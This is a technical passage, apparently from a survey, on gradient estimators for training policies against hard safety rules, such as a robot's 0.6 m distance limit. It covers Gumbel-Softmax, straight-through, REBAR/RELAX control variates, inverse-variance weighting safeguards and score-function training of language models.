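A smoothing is sound if a positive smooth value guarantees that the rollout obeys the rule, which requires underestimating both the minimum and the maximum. Damera and colleagues use a sound smoothing called sparsemax, whose error has a known limit. Its derivative is exactly zero for every moment whose margin is far enough from the extreme one, whereas log-sum-exp gives every moment some weight. They tested it on planning for two robot arms that share a hand-off zone, where only one arm may occupy a cell at a time. Their solver ran up to 27 times faster than one using a sound form of log-sum-exp in standard software. They planned trajectories rather than training a policy, but the smoothed rule would enter a policy's loss in the same way. Differentiable automata are the counterpart for rules about the order of discrete actions.

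### A classifier that imitates the verdict

Sometimes the rule is a program that nobody can smooth by hand, or a panel of human judges. The trainer can then collect examples of behaviour with their verdicts, fit a neural network to predict the verdict, and differentiate the network. Driving research uses collision classifiers of this kind.

Ramapuram and Webb (2019), in *Improving Discrete Latent Representations With Differentiable Approximation Bridges*, kept the hard function in the forward calculation and used the imitating network only for derivatives. They trained this network alongside the main model, on the inputs the main model was currently producing, and discarded it after training. In one test, models used a hard three-way step function to help sort lists of numbers. They sorted 80–87% of 15-number lists without a mistake using this method, compared with 1.9% when a smooth curve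 replaced the hard function altogether.

Unlike the hand-written formulas, the classifier is reliable only near the behaviour it has seen, and the policy changes during training. The policy may therefore learn behaviour that the classifier wrongly passes, a risk similar to the one Kirsch and colleagues warn about with fitted simulators. Checking the current policy's rollouts against the exact rule would expose the error.

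### Smoothing a choice: Gumbel-Softmax

So far the action has been a continuous distance. A choice between passing on the left and passing on the right needs its own smoothing. The method Maddison and colleagues introduced in 2016 starts by rewriting a random choice as a calculation on separately drawn noise. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) independently found the distribution this method uses, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*.

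To sample option i with probability πᵢ, we can draw uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each option, compute the Gumbel noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and choose the option with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. This works because tᵢ = −log uᵢ behaves like an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1, and log πᵢ + gᵢ = −log(tᵢ/πᵢ). The largest score therefore belongs to the option with the shortest rescaled wait, tᵢ/πᵢ, and this is option i with probability πᵢ.

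All the randomness now sits in the noise, but picking the largest score is still a jump. The relaxation replaces it with a softmax at temperature τ:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The yᵢ are positive, sum to 1 and are differentiable with respect to the πᵢ. As τ falls to zero, one of them approaches 1 and the rest approach 0.

Suppose the policy goes left with probability 0.3, and the noise is 1.5 for left and 0.25 for right. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives scores of 0.30 and −0.11, so the robot goes left. The blend is 60% left and 40% right at τ = 1, and 98% left at τ = 0.1. Its sensitivity to the policy's log-odds is y(1 − y)/τ, where y is the weight on left. This is at most 0.25 at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 it reaches 2.5 when the scores are tied and falls almost to zero when one is far ahead. Low temperatures therefore concentrate the gradient in the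 few samples where the scores are close, much as a sharp loss concentrates it in near misses.

Jang and colleagues compared estimators on a model with discrete internal units that predicts the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. Gumbel-Softmax reached a loss of 59.0, against 73.1 for the score-function estimator and 63.0 for its best variant with a control variate. Maddison and colleagues tested their relaxation against stronger score-function methods and found smaller differences. On the same kind of task with two layers of binary units, the relaxation had a lower loss (58.5 against 61.4) when the training objective used one sample, but a higher loss (53.4 against 51.8) when it used 50.

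### Straight-through gradients

A blend of left and right can be worse than either, because a robot that steers 60% left and 40% right heads almost straight for the person. Kirsch and colleagues note that no actuator in the heating network can run a fractional operating mode.

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice when it runs the simulation and uses a smooth stand-in only when it computes derivatives. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives the standard one-line construction:

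y_ST = stopgrad(y − ỹ) + ỹ

Here y is the hard choice, ỹ is the soft one, and stopgrad marks a quantity the software should treat as a constant. The expression has the value of y but the derivative of ỹ. In the original version, ỹ is the probability itself, which according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) amounts to replacing the derivative of the sampling step with the identity. In the Gumbel version, ỹ is the blend from the formula above.

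The simulation is now exact, but the gradient is approximate. The true gradient depends on differences in cost between options, such as the cost of left minus the cost of right. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) retraces a derivation showing that the original version of the estimator replaces each difference with a linear approximation, based on the slope at the sampled option. This is accurate when the cost is close to linear between the options.

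The original straight-through gradient can have the wrong sign when a person stands between left and right. Suppose left passes break the rule 10% of the time and right passes 30% of the time. Let y be the share of left in the blend, and let the smooth cost be 0.3 + 2y − 2.2y², which peaks where the person stands. The violation rate falls by 0.2 per unit of probability moved to the left, so the policy should go left more often. The slope of the cost is −2.4 at the left end and +2 at the right end. If the policy goes left with probability 0.3, the straight-through gradient averages 0.3 × (−2.4) + 0.7 × 2 = +0.68. Because this is positive, training would make the robot pass on the right more often, where violations are three times as common.

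### Finite-order relaxation

He and Wu prove that no reweighting of slopes can fix this for every cost function. For example, a smooth cost can be zero at every option except one, where it has a flat-topped bump. As with the yes-or-no rule, the slope is then zero at every option that can be sampled, so any weighted average of the slopes is zero, even though changing the probability of the option with the bump changes the expected cost.

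Their method, Fini, therefore guarantees an exact gradient only for polynomial costs up to a chosen degree. Among the weights that achieve this, it uses those with the smallest variance. For the left-or-right choice and degree 2, Fini multiplies the slope by 1/(2 × 0.3) after a left pass and by 1/(2 × 0.7) after a right pass. The average is then (−2.4 + 2)/2 = −0.2, which is correct. But the variance is about 6.2 per pass, compared with only 0.7 for the score-function estimator on raw verdicts for this simple choice.

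Fini has no temperature to tune, and the sampled choice stays discrete. The tests by He and Wu mainly used models with hidden counts, such as how often a neuron fires. In a model where degree 2 is exact, the standard deviation of Fini's gradient error was about a fifth of the best specialised method's, even after they had tuned that method's temperature. On a neural sequence model, Fini scored −330.60, matching the specialised method's −330.62, while the score-function estimator scored −333.23. Fini was also the fastest method in every timing test.

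Higher degrees are not always better, since the variance of the degree-4 version grows without bound for rare counts. None of these tests involved an agent or a rule. The method could replace Gumbel-Softmax for the robot's discrete actions, but not the relaxation of the 0.6 m limit, because it still needs a smooth cost function.

### What annealing the temperature does

Annealing means starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training. Early on, the gradients are biased but steady, and every option receives some signal, so the policy quickly finds a reasonable region. Later, when the policy needs finer corrections, the lower temperature removes much of the bias. Jang and colleagues let τ decay exponentially to a floor of 0.5 in some experiments, and Kirsch and colleagues lowered it from 2 to 0.1. The temperature must stay above zero because the jump returns at zero. *STLCG++*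 describes the same practice for smooth minima and maxima, and the robot's trainer could lower t from 0.15 m to 0.05 m.

If the temperature is too high, a model may also learn to rely on blends that carry more information than a discrete choice could, and then perform badly when the choices are made discrete. Maddison and colleagues call this drop in performance the integrality gap. As a conservative guide, they suggest a temperature of at most 1/(n − 1) for n options, which is 1 for two options and 0.25 for five. They kept their temperatures fixed and did not find annealing important.

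There is no general formula for the best temperature τ. *A hitchhiker's guide to Poisson gradient estimation* (2026) searched for one and found that the best value depends heavily on the function being optimised. It also depends on rollout length. In the simulations in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, the bias at τ = 1 grew with every time step, very low temperatures gave extremely variable estimates, and τ = 0.5 kept both bias and variance small.

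With straight-through gradients, lowering the temperature may not remove the bias at all. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) attributes the remaining bias to the mismatch between the hard choice in the simulation and the blend in the derivative. In an extreme case, the cost is flat at both the left and right ends, so the straight-through gradient is zero at every temperature, however much the two ends differ in cost.

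### District heating with discrete modes

Kirsch and colleagues trained a controller for a heating network with a gas boiler, an electric boiler, a storage tank and four groups of customers. Every five minutes, the controller decides whether the tank should charge, discharge or hold and whether the electric boiler should run, and it sets temperatures, flows and power. They used straight-through Gumbel gradients, backpropagated through complete 48-hour rollouts of 576 steps. To keep the gradients stable over that many steps, they capped gradient size, annealed the Gumbel temperature and used recurrent networks designed for long sequences.

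Kirsch and colleagues then tested the controller on a separate, more detailed simulator, where it cut operating costs by 30% compared with a rule-based industrial controller and was cheaper in all 400 test runs. The rule-based controller ran its boilers mostly according to the time of day, so much of the saving came from reacting to electricity prices. They did not train a score-function controller for comparison.

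Their most useful finding for discrete rules is that training with Gumbel noise reduces unnecessary switching. A controller trained without it achieved almost the same cost, €148.7 against €146.2 over two days, but switched the electric boiler's power a median of 51.5 times instead of 4. Making the penalty on switching a hundred times larger did not fix this. Without noise, a decision that wins narrowly produces the same simulation as one that wins easily, so training does little to favour the clearer decision. Noise sometimes flips a narrow decision and raises the cost, which pushes the controller towards clear-cut decisions.

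Boldocký, Dadras Javan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve Parametric Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Problems via Differentiable Predictive Control*, had earlier trained controllers for a simpler thermal system. They tried straight-through gradients from a sigmoid, from Gumbel-Softmax and from a rounding threshold learned by the network. Their controllers came close to the optimal solution without the slow search needed to find it.

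### Drone flight through a differentiable simulator

Li and colleagues' drone is the strongest recent example for a rule about distance. Their network turns depth images directly into thrust and rotation commands, and the gradient runs back through a detailed model of the drone's flight. They trained it with SHAC, a pathwise method that cuts rollouts into short segments and adds a critic's estimate at the end of each. PPO failed to learn the same task, even after they tuned it. In earlier work that modeled the drone as a moving point, PPO did only slightly worse than the pathwise method. The derivatives seem to help more as the physics becomes more complicated.

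Li and colleagues' drone completed 390 of 400 flights through simulated forests, with four tree densities and commanded speeds of 3 to 12 m/s. Newton, which also learned through a differentiable simulator but with the simplified physics, completed 382. A conventional planner completed 215, and a policy trained to imitate an expert completed 123. Each rival flew in its own simulator with the same scenery, so small differences mean little. Li and colleagues' drone also flew among trees outdoors with no further training, reaching 7.5 m/s.

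The comparison with PPO is between ways of computing the gradient. Li and colleagues report no run in which the penalty depended only on whether a collision occurred, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of using derivatives from the benefit of using a graded cost.

Li and colleagues also describe how a distance-based cost can teach a drone the wrong behaviour. The gradient of the cost points directly away from the nearest obstacle. For a drone flying straight at a wide wall, that direction is backwards, so the drone learns to brake when it should fly around. They call the area in front of such an obstacle a "death zone". They corrected the problem by shifting the obstacle's nearest point sideways in the calculation, by an angle that depends on the distance and the direction of flight, so that the gradient points past the obstacle. The exact rule would not have needed this correction,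 because it scores braking and turning the same as long as the drone does not crash.

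## The case for combining the two gradients

Training on the exact rule aims at the right target but learns almost nothing from near misses. Training on a smooth substitute learns from near misses but aims at a slightly different target. Several methods combine them, keeping the exact rule as the target and using the substitute only to reduce noise. They either subtract the substitute in a way that cancels its bias, or take a weighted average of the two gradients. (Proxy constraints, and schemes that send an imitation loss through one gradient and an infraction loss through the other, divide the work differently.)

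### Cancelling the substitute's bias

A trainer can estimate the gradient of a smooth loss L with the score function or with the pathwise method. Both are unbiased for that gradient, so the difference between them averages zero. This makes the difference usable as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts to reduce noise. Subtracting it from the exact rule's score-function estimate gives

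g = V(d)·s − [L(d)·s − L′(d)] = [V(d) − L(d)]·s + L′(d)

where s = (d − μ)/σ² is the gradient of the log-probability. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, call this estimator LAX. On average, the term with V − L equals the gradient of the violation rate minus the gradient of the average smooth loss. The term L′ then adds the smooth loss's gradient back. However crude L is, it affects only the variance.

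Here is the estimator on the four passes from the earlier worked update, with t = 0.15 m:

| Distance d (m) | V | L | (V − L)·s | L′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 0.93 | 0 | 0.014 | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| 0.78 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.61 | −1.29 | −0.68 |
| 0.57 | 1 | 0.579 | −6.17 | −2.61 | −8.78 |

The average is −2.4 per metre, compared with −3.6 for the score function alone and a true value of −0.36. All three compliant passes now push the robot away from the person, and the violating pass dominates the average less.

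The correction can look odd in a single pass. At 0.62 m the sum is +2.9, which pushes the robot towards the person even though it only just complied with the rule. This happens because the substitute counts that pass as 0.45 of a violation and the rule counts it as none, so the estimator has to correct for the difference.

The variance per pass falls from 5.7 to 1.7 at t = 0.15, and to 2.3 at t = 0.05. At t = 0.15, estimating the gradient with a 10% standard error takes about 1,300 passes instead of 4,400. In violation-free batches of 64, where the score function provides almost no gradient signal, the combined estimate averages −0.18 with a scatter of 0.07, so it nearly always has the right sign.

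Compliant passes supply exactly half of the gradient here at any temperature, because L is 0.5 at the boundary. The other half must come from violations, which limits the method as the robot improves. At a mean distance of 1.05 m, the number of passes needed falls only from 74,000 to about 36,000.

A different L could do better. In this one-parameter example, one curve removes the variance completely, so every pass gives exactly −0.36. Its value is 0.98 at the boundary, 0.19 at 0.75 m and still 0.07 at 0.9 m. It slopes gently across distances where the robot often passes, so the best control variate is not the closest copy of the rule. The formula for this curve contains the gradient the trainer is trying to estimate, so nobody can write it down in advance, but a network can learn to approximate it.

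Grathwohl and colleagues propose using a network as L and training it alongside the policy to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. The average of g does not depend on L, so L affects the variance only through the average of g², and one sample gives an unbiased estimate of how that average changes with the network's weights. The network takes the state and the action as inputs, so derivatives have to run only from its output back to the action, and the simulator need not be differentiable.

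### REBAR and RELAX

When the robot must choose between left and right, the action has no derivative either. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) handles this case by applying the same idea to the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. Here b is the discrete choice, f(b) is its cost, and z is the noisy score that determines b. For two options, z is the policy's log-odds for left plus random noise, and the robot goes left if z is positive. The function c(z) is a smooth cost evaluated at the blend of left and right that z produces.

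One could use the LAX formula directly, with z as the action. However, the gradient of log p(z) varies with every detail of z, including details that make no difference to the choice. Tucker and colleagues therefore draw a second score, z̃, from among the scores that would have led to the same choice b. The estimator becomes

g = [f(b) − c(z̃)]·∇log p(b) + ∇c(z) − ∇c(z̃)

The product rule shows why the bias cancels. Let m(b) be the average of c(z̃) given the choice b. The average of c(z) over all scores is then the sum of p(b)·m(b) over the options, and its gradient is

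∇E[c(z)] = E[m(b)·∇log p(b)] + E[∇m(b)]

The left side is the average of the added term, ∇c(z), and the two terms on the right are the averages of the two subtracted terms. The terms with c therefore cancel on average, leaving f(b)·∇log p(b), the exact score-function gradient.

In the earlier case, where a person stood between the two options, the straight-through gradient averaged +0.68 when the correct value was −0.2. A control variate built from the same misleading cost curve would leave the average at −0.2. The curve could make the estimate noisy, but it could not send the robot to the wrong side on average.

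Tucker and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a model picks b = 0 or b = 1 to minimise the average of (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for 0 and 0.3025 for 1, so the best policy always picks 0. But the relaxation also allows values in between, and b = 0.45 has zero loss. Training on the relaxation settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1, whereas REBAR and the other unbiased estimators found the best policy. Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready (2018), in *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization over Discrete Distributions*, traced this failure to a relaxed gradient with the wrong sign over a wide range of probabilities. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the temperature is an adequate remedy in a problem this small.

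REBAR is unbiased at every temperature, so training can adjust the temperature to reduce the variance of its gradient estimates. Tucker and colleagues tested REBAR on networks with layers of 200 random binary units, trained on images of handwritten characters, and it had the lowest variance of the unbiased methods they compared. In one model, a fixed temperature of 0.1 helped only early in training, while an adaptive temperature continued to help.

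REBAR needs a cost that is known and differentiable, and evaluates it at blends of the discrete choices. A checker that accepts only "left" or "right" can't score a blend such as 60% left. RELAX, from Grathwohl and colleagues, keeps REBAR's formula but uses a trained network as c, so it runs the checker only on real choices.

They compared these estimators with advantage actor-critic, a standard score-function method with a learned baseline. They used RELAX where actions were discrete and LAX where they were continuous:

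| Task | Episodes with actor-critic | Episodes with RELAX or LAX |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,152 | 472 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 162,374 | 68,712 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6,243 | 2,067 |

These tasks are simple and none has a safety rule, but they show that a learned control variate can more than halve the number of rollouts when the environment is a black box.

### What the correction costs

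A REBAR step takes twice the computation of a plain score-function or relaxed step. Tucker and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give the plain score-function method two samples, which would halve its variance. REBAR also needs one pass per layer in a network with several layers of random choices. A robot that makes 200 choices in sequence has a similar structure, although a learned network that scores each action separately avoids the repeated passes.

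Andriyash and colleagues rewrote REBAR as a relaxed gradient plus two corrections that remove its bias. One correction includes the gradient of log p(b), whose variance grows in proportion to 1/(q(1 − q)) as the probability q of an option approaches 0 or 1. This factor is 4 when q is 50% and 51 when q is 2%. The correction therefore has high variance when an agent rarely picks the forbidden option, and training can then be slower than with the biased relaxed gradient alone.

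To reduce computation, Andriyash and colleagues designed RELAX+, which fits the network directly to the difference between the true objective and the relaxed one. They found that it required about 40% less computation than RELAX. An adjustable parameter can also scale down the noisy correction, but using less than the full correction reintroduces some bias.

Better optimisation with a learned control variate can also make results on new data worse. With RELAX, linear models of handwritten digits matched REBAR's best held-out score in 531 passes through the training images instead of 857. But nonlinear models trained with RELAX scored better than those trained with REBAR on the training images and worse on new ones, and Grathwohl and colleagues suspected overfitting.

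Some unbiased methods reduce noise by evaluating more outcomes. Andriyash and colleagues describe one that compares both options for every binary choice, which takes M + 1 evaluations for M independent choices. Another method, ARM, takes two evaluations regardless of the number of choices, but has more variance. Extra evaluations take little compute when the rule is applied to a stored answer, but much more when each one requires a new 200-step rollout.

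### Newer estimators

In *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective*, Sornwanee (2026) proposes estimators that check the exact rule once per sample and need neither a smooth cost nor a trained network. In the simplest version, for a single choice between left and right, a fair coin flip determines which option to try. If x is the policy's probability of choosing left, the estimator multiplies the cost by 2x after trying left and by 2(1 − x) after trying right, so its average is the policy's expected cost. The weights are smooth in x, so the estimator can be differentiated. Its derivative is twice the cost after trying left and minus twice the cost after trying right, which averages to the left cost minus the right cost, the exact gradient of the expected cost.

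The coin-flip estimator has a lower variance than the score-function estimator when violations are rare. If left always breaks the rule and right never does, the score-function estimator has a variance of (1 − x)/x, or 49 when the policy goes left 2% of the time. The coin-flip estimator has a variance of 1, but it achieves this by going left in half of the training runs, which is acceptable in a simulator but not beside a real person. Sornwanee proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, no estimator of this form can sample options at the policy's own rates.

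The weights also multiply across choices. With 20 independent choices, each 90% certain, the average square of the combined coin-flip weight is about 20,000. Sornwanee's largest test had 30 binary choices and a broad region of good solutions worth 18. The new estimators found this region, while the score-function method and ARM usually got stuck at a solution worth 3. RELAX tended to do even better, but it also required training a network.

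*Beyond ReinMax* applies control variates to ReinMax, a refined straight-through gradient that is exact for objectives up to degree 2. Averaging out some of ReinMax's noise adds further bias. The ReinMax-CV estimator corrects this by subtracting a Gumbel straight-through estimate and adding back a lower-variance estimate of its mean, which has no closed form. The correction removes only the added bias and leaves ReinMax's own, so the gradient can still be biased for a general rule.

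### Weighting by inverse variance

The other way to combine the gradients is to average them:

g = α·g₁ + (1 − α)·g₀

where g₁ is the pathwise gradient, g₀ is the score-function gradient, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If the estimates are uncorrelated and have variances v₁ and v₀, the variance of the mixture is α²v₁ + (1 − α)²v₀. It is smallest when

α = v₀/(v₀ + v₁)

The less noisy gradient gets more weight, and the mixture is less noisy than either. Suh and colleagues use separate rollouts for the two gradients to keep them uncorrelated.

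For the robot at t = 0.05, v₀ is 5.7 and v₁ is 2.0. The weight on the pathwise gradient is therefore 0.74, and the mixture's variance is 1.5. But the mixture also has 74% of the substitute's bias. Inverse-variance weighting does not account for bias, so it is sound only when both gradients have the same target.

Suh and colleagues use a step function to show how badly the rule can fail. They add normal noise to a parameter and score the result 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This score has the same form as the verdict in the robot example. The pathwise gradient and its measured variance are again both zero, so the formula sets α to v₀/(v₀ + 0) = 1 and discards the unbiased gradient.

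### Empirical bias

Making the step continuous does not fully solve the problem. Suh and colleagues replace the step with a steep ramp of width ν, as many simulators do for friction. The pathwise gradient is now unbiased, but it is nonzero only when a sample lands on the ramp. As with the robot's sharpened substitute, the true variance grows in proportion to 1/ν as the ramp narrows. A small batch usually misses the ramp altogether, so every sample gives the same wrong gradient of zero.

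They call this empirical bias. An estimator has (β, Δ, S)-empirical bias if, with probability at least 1 − β, a sample falls in a group whose average is at least Δ from the true average, and every sample in the group is within S of the group's average. When β and S are small and Δ is large, nearly all samples are close to each other but far from the true average. For example, suppose a gradient estimate is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Its true average is 1 and its variance is 99, but 37% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros.

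The robot's substitute already had this problem at t = 1 cm, and sharpening it further also gives the wrong weights. At t = 1 mm, the true pathwise variance is about 100, so the pathwise gradient should get a weight of only 0.05. But 83% of batches of 64 contain no pass within 4 mm of the boundary, and outside that strip the slope is almost zero. In most batches that contain a violation, weighting by the measured variances would therefore put nearly all the weight on the pathwise gradient.

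### The 2022 safeguard

Suh and colleagues use the score-function gradient to check the pathwise one. Let B be the distance between the two estimates, and let ε be a margin of error that covers the score-function estimate with high probability. The mixture lies αB from the score-function estimate, so its distance from the true gradient is at most αB + ε. The trainer chooses a tolerance γ and requires

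αB + ε ≤ γ

The method uses the inverse-variance weight if it satisfies this condition and otherwise lowers α to (γ − ε)/B. If ε alone exceeds γ, there are too few samples to check anything, and the method uses only the score function.

Suppose the robot's trainer mixes in the t = 0.15 substitute, with γ = 0.2 and the margin ε set to two standard errors. With 1,000 passes, ε is 0.15. The inverse-variance weight is 0.90, but the gradients differ by about 0.33, so the safeguard cuts the weight to 0.15. With 100 passes, ε rises to 0.48 and the weight drops to zero, so the method uses only the noisier gradient when samples are scarce.

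Onoda, Parmas and colleagues re-ran the 2022 experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) and found that this weakness mattered. The best γ varied widely between tasks and changed with the sample size. Their settings ranged from 0.005 to 100 million, although their table lists 10 million for the task at the upper end. Part of this spread is unavoidable, because γ is an absolute error and the tasks measure cost on different scales.

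Their own method, DDCG, keeps inverse-variance weighting but first tests whether the pathwise gradients are believable. If a cost varies a lot between samples, its slopes should add up to that variation. The test requires

v₁ + εᵥ ≥ 2(1 − c)·Var(f)/σ² − 2·|average pathwise gradient|²

where Var(f) is the variance of the cost, εᵥ allows for error in measuring v₁, and c sets how far the cost may depart from a quadratic curve. If the test fails, the method switches to the score function. On the robot's raw verdict, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.4 for c = 0.3. The test fails, as it should, because the verdicts vary and their slopes do not.

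The test does not rely on the noisy score-function estimate. In a simple linear problem with 128 dimensions, Onoda and colleagues found that the 2022 method's statistic needed about 65 times more samples to reach the same relative precision. They used c = 0.3 in every DDCG experiment, and values from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well on the optimisation tasks where they varied it.

### Walls, springs, friction and tennis

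The goal in the ball-with-wall task is to find the throwing angle that sends a ball furthest, and the distance jumps at the angle where the ball just clears the wall. With 1,000 samples, inverse-variance weighting gave the pathwise gradient too much weight near this jump, while both safeguards reduced that weight. With 10 samples, the 2022 method set the pathwise weight to zero everywhere, but DDCG still used pathwise gradients where the objective was smooth.

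In the block-pushing task, both safeguards gave more weight to the pathwise gradient when the spring was soft and there were 100 samples. With three samples, the 2022 method reverted to the score function and learned more slowly, while DDCG did neither. When the spring was 100 times stiffer, both safeguards set weights close to those of plain inverse-variance weighting and still succeeded, so the stiffness had mainly added variance rather than the bias Onoda and colleagues expected.

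In the friction task, one object drags another towards a goal, and the force changes abruptly when the contact starts to slip. The pathwise gradient and inverse-variance weighting both stalled after crossing that threshold, while the two safeguarded methods kept improving. The 2022 code had used a poor γ for this task, so Onoda and colleagues retuned it to 30,000, but that value stopped working well with only five samples.

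In the tennis task, a paddle controlled by 21 parameters must bounce a ball to a target over 200 time steps. The pathwise gradient and inverse-variance weighting stalled again, because a small change can turn a hit into a miss. Both safeguarded methods kept improving and reached the same final performance.

### Stiffened contacts in CartPole, Ant and Hopper

Onoda and colleagues then used standard control benchmarks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Ant is a four-legged walker, and Hopper has one leg. To make bias more likely, the researchers made ground contact 10 times stiffer for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper.

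IVW-H, the method tested on these tasks, computes a separate inverse-variance weight for each time step and each action dimension. It measures the variances across rollouts that are already running in parallel, so it needs no additional simulation. The gradient estimate for a leg's actions can therefore rely on pathwise gradients in mid-stride and on the score function at the moment of impact.

On CartPole, every method except the pure score function reached a similar reward. IVW-H did best on both Ant and Hopper. The 2022 safeguard did no better than plain inverse-variance weighting on Ant, even after tuning. On Hopper, the score function alone beat the pathwise gradient alone, but mixtures of the two did well. GIPPO, a rival method that adds simulator gradients to PPO, failed to learn Hopper with the stiff contacts but succeeded with the normal ones.

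Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance was the main obstacle here. They tried values of γ from 10 to 1 million, and none made the 2022 safeguard consistently better than plain weighting. They argue that some value should have done so if empirical bias had been the problem.

This argument relies on the 2022 safeguard to detect bias, but the same paper shows that the safeguard is noisy and hard to tune. Onoda and colleagues did not run DDCG, their better detector, on CartPole, Ant or Hopper. The results show that careful weighting is enough to perform well on these benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that empirical bias was absent.

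The disagreement is therefore about how often jumps decide the outcome. Suh and colleagues expect them to matter in most contact-rich robotics, and they show that a biased gradient can lead to a worse solution rather than only slow down learning. Onoda and colleagues reproduce those failures but do not see them on the standard benchmarks. The tasks may explain much of the difference. In ball-with-wall and tennis, success depends on which side of a jump the agent ends up on. A walker makes many contacts in each run, and no single contact need decide its score.

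### The break-even sample size

For the robot, the t = 0.05 substitute was more accurate than the exact rule in batches of up to about 1,100 passes. That figure is the number of passes at which their mean squared errors are equal:

N = (v₀ − v₁)/bias²

Above this number, the exact rule is more accurate. If differentiating a pass doubles the compute it needs, the same compute budget allows twice as many score-function passes, and the substitute stops being more accurate at about 250 of its own passes.

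Knowing the bias would also improve the weighted average. With N passes for each gradient, the weight on the substitute that minimizes mean squared error is v₀/(v₀ + v₁ + N·bias²). This weight falls as N grows, and for this substitute it is 0.72 with 64 passes, 0.52 with 1,000 and 0.14 with 10,000. But a trainer rarely knows the bias, and estimating it requires the same score-function samples that the mixture was meant to save.

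The control variate does not need this information. With the crude t = 0.15 substitute, it gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 1.7. This estimate is more accurate than the t = 0.05 substitute at every sample size, and beyond about 25 passes it is more accurate than a substitute of this form at any temperature. The figure of 1,100 therefore applies only when a trainer must choose between the two gradients.

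The break-even of 1,100 passes also applies only to a single update. Over many small updates, random errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias accumulates. If the policy changes little over the run, 100 updates of 64 passes each behave more like one estimate from 6,400 passes. Bias can therefore matter even when each batch is much smaller than 1,100 passes.

### From physical contact to social rules

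The tests by Suh and Onoda and their colleagues involved walls, springs, friction and impacts, and none of them measured violations of a rule about people. Their results apply best when human behaviour is itself discontinuous. For example, a pedestrian may step aside if the robot slows early but keep walking if it slows slightly later. A small change in the robot's timing then causes an abrupt change in the distance between them, as happens with the ball's path at the top of the wall, and a pathwise gradient can miss the change in the same way.

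A rule with a threshold differs from the physics experiments, where both gradients target the same cost function and the pathwise one goes wrong because that function has jumps. With a 0.6 m rule, the raw verdict provides no pathwise gradient to mix in, so the trainer has to introduce a substitute, which has its own target. The substitute's gradient is biased in every batch, whether or not the batch misses a rare event.

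DDCG's test can miss this bias. If it compares the robot's exact verdicts with gradients from the t = 0.15 substitute, the measured gradient variance is about 0.60 and the required minimum is about 0.43, so the test accepts the substitute even though its gradient is nearly twice the true one. The 2022 safeguard compares the gradients directly and would detect the difference, given enough passes. For thresholds that people write into a rule, the control variate is the safer combination because its average stays correct without any such test.

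Many social rules offer even less to combine. If a panel of people judges whether a robot behaved considerately, the only available differentiable substitute is a learned one, as in RELAX, and training it requires enough verdicts. A rule about equal treatment compares rates across groups, so a single rollout can't be judged alone. The formulas still apply to each group's rate, but none of these experiments shows how much noise they would remove.

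## Sample cost for text, action sequences and images

The robot makes one choice per pass, so counting passes was enough to compare the two gradients. A language model makes thousands of choices before a checker marks its answer, and an image generator makes dozens, each involving thousands of numbers. Counting only rollouts would therefore leave out the work of running the checker, the memory that backpropagation needs, and the time that the hardware spends waiting.

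### Why text training uses score-function gradients

In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 40,315 mathematics questions, with eight answers per question and up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. One pass through the set takes about 320,000 rollouts, as many checks, and up to 2.6 billion tokens. Each check returns a single yes or no. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes PPO as inherently sample-inefficient because it keeps needing new rollouts from the current policy.

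In return, the score-function method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. *GradAlign* (2026) proves this for the case where samples are fresh and the update uses no clipping, no division by the standard deviation and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

A pathwise gradient might provide more information per answer, but neither the choice of a token nor the proof checker's result is differentiable. Gumbel-Softmax can make the choice differentiable by feeding the model a blend of tokens, but a proof checker cannot parse a blend. The trainer would therefore also need a network that predicts the checker's result from blended text. That network would have to recognise correct mathematics, which is much harder than measuring a distance.

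The pathwise gradient also takes more time per answer. It has to run backwards through the answer one token at a time, because each blend depends on the blends before it. The score-function update can process all the tokens in parallel, because they are fixed once the answer is finished.

### SofT-GRPO: Gumbel noise without a pathwise gradient

In "soft thinking", a model's input at each reasoning step is the probability-weighted average of the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), rather than the embedding of a single chosen token. This blend can carry more information than one token, but the procedure is deterministic, so every rollout for a question is the same and training has no differences to compare. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) proposes adding Gumbel noise because it gives the blends a well-defined probability density, which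 a policy gradient needs.

Zheng and colleagues build their method on this idea. They treat the noisy scores as the agent's action. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the noise is εᵢ, the noisy score is gᵢ = log pᵢ + εᵢ, and the log-density of all the scores is

Σᵢ [ −(gᵢ − log pᵢ) − exp(−(gᵢ − log pᵢ)) ]

For a given rollout, the derivative with respect to log pᵢ is 1 − exp(−εᵢ). Its average is zero, as a score function's should be, because exp(−εᵢ) has a mean of 1. The update multiplies this derivative by the checker's score for the answer relative to its group, as in ordinary GRPO. No derivative passes through the blend, the later reasoning or the checker. The model still writes its final answer in ordinary tokens, so the checker can apply the exact rule.

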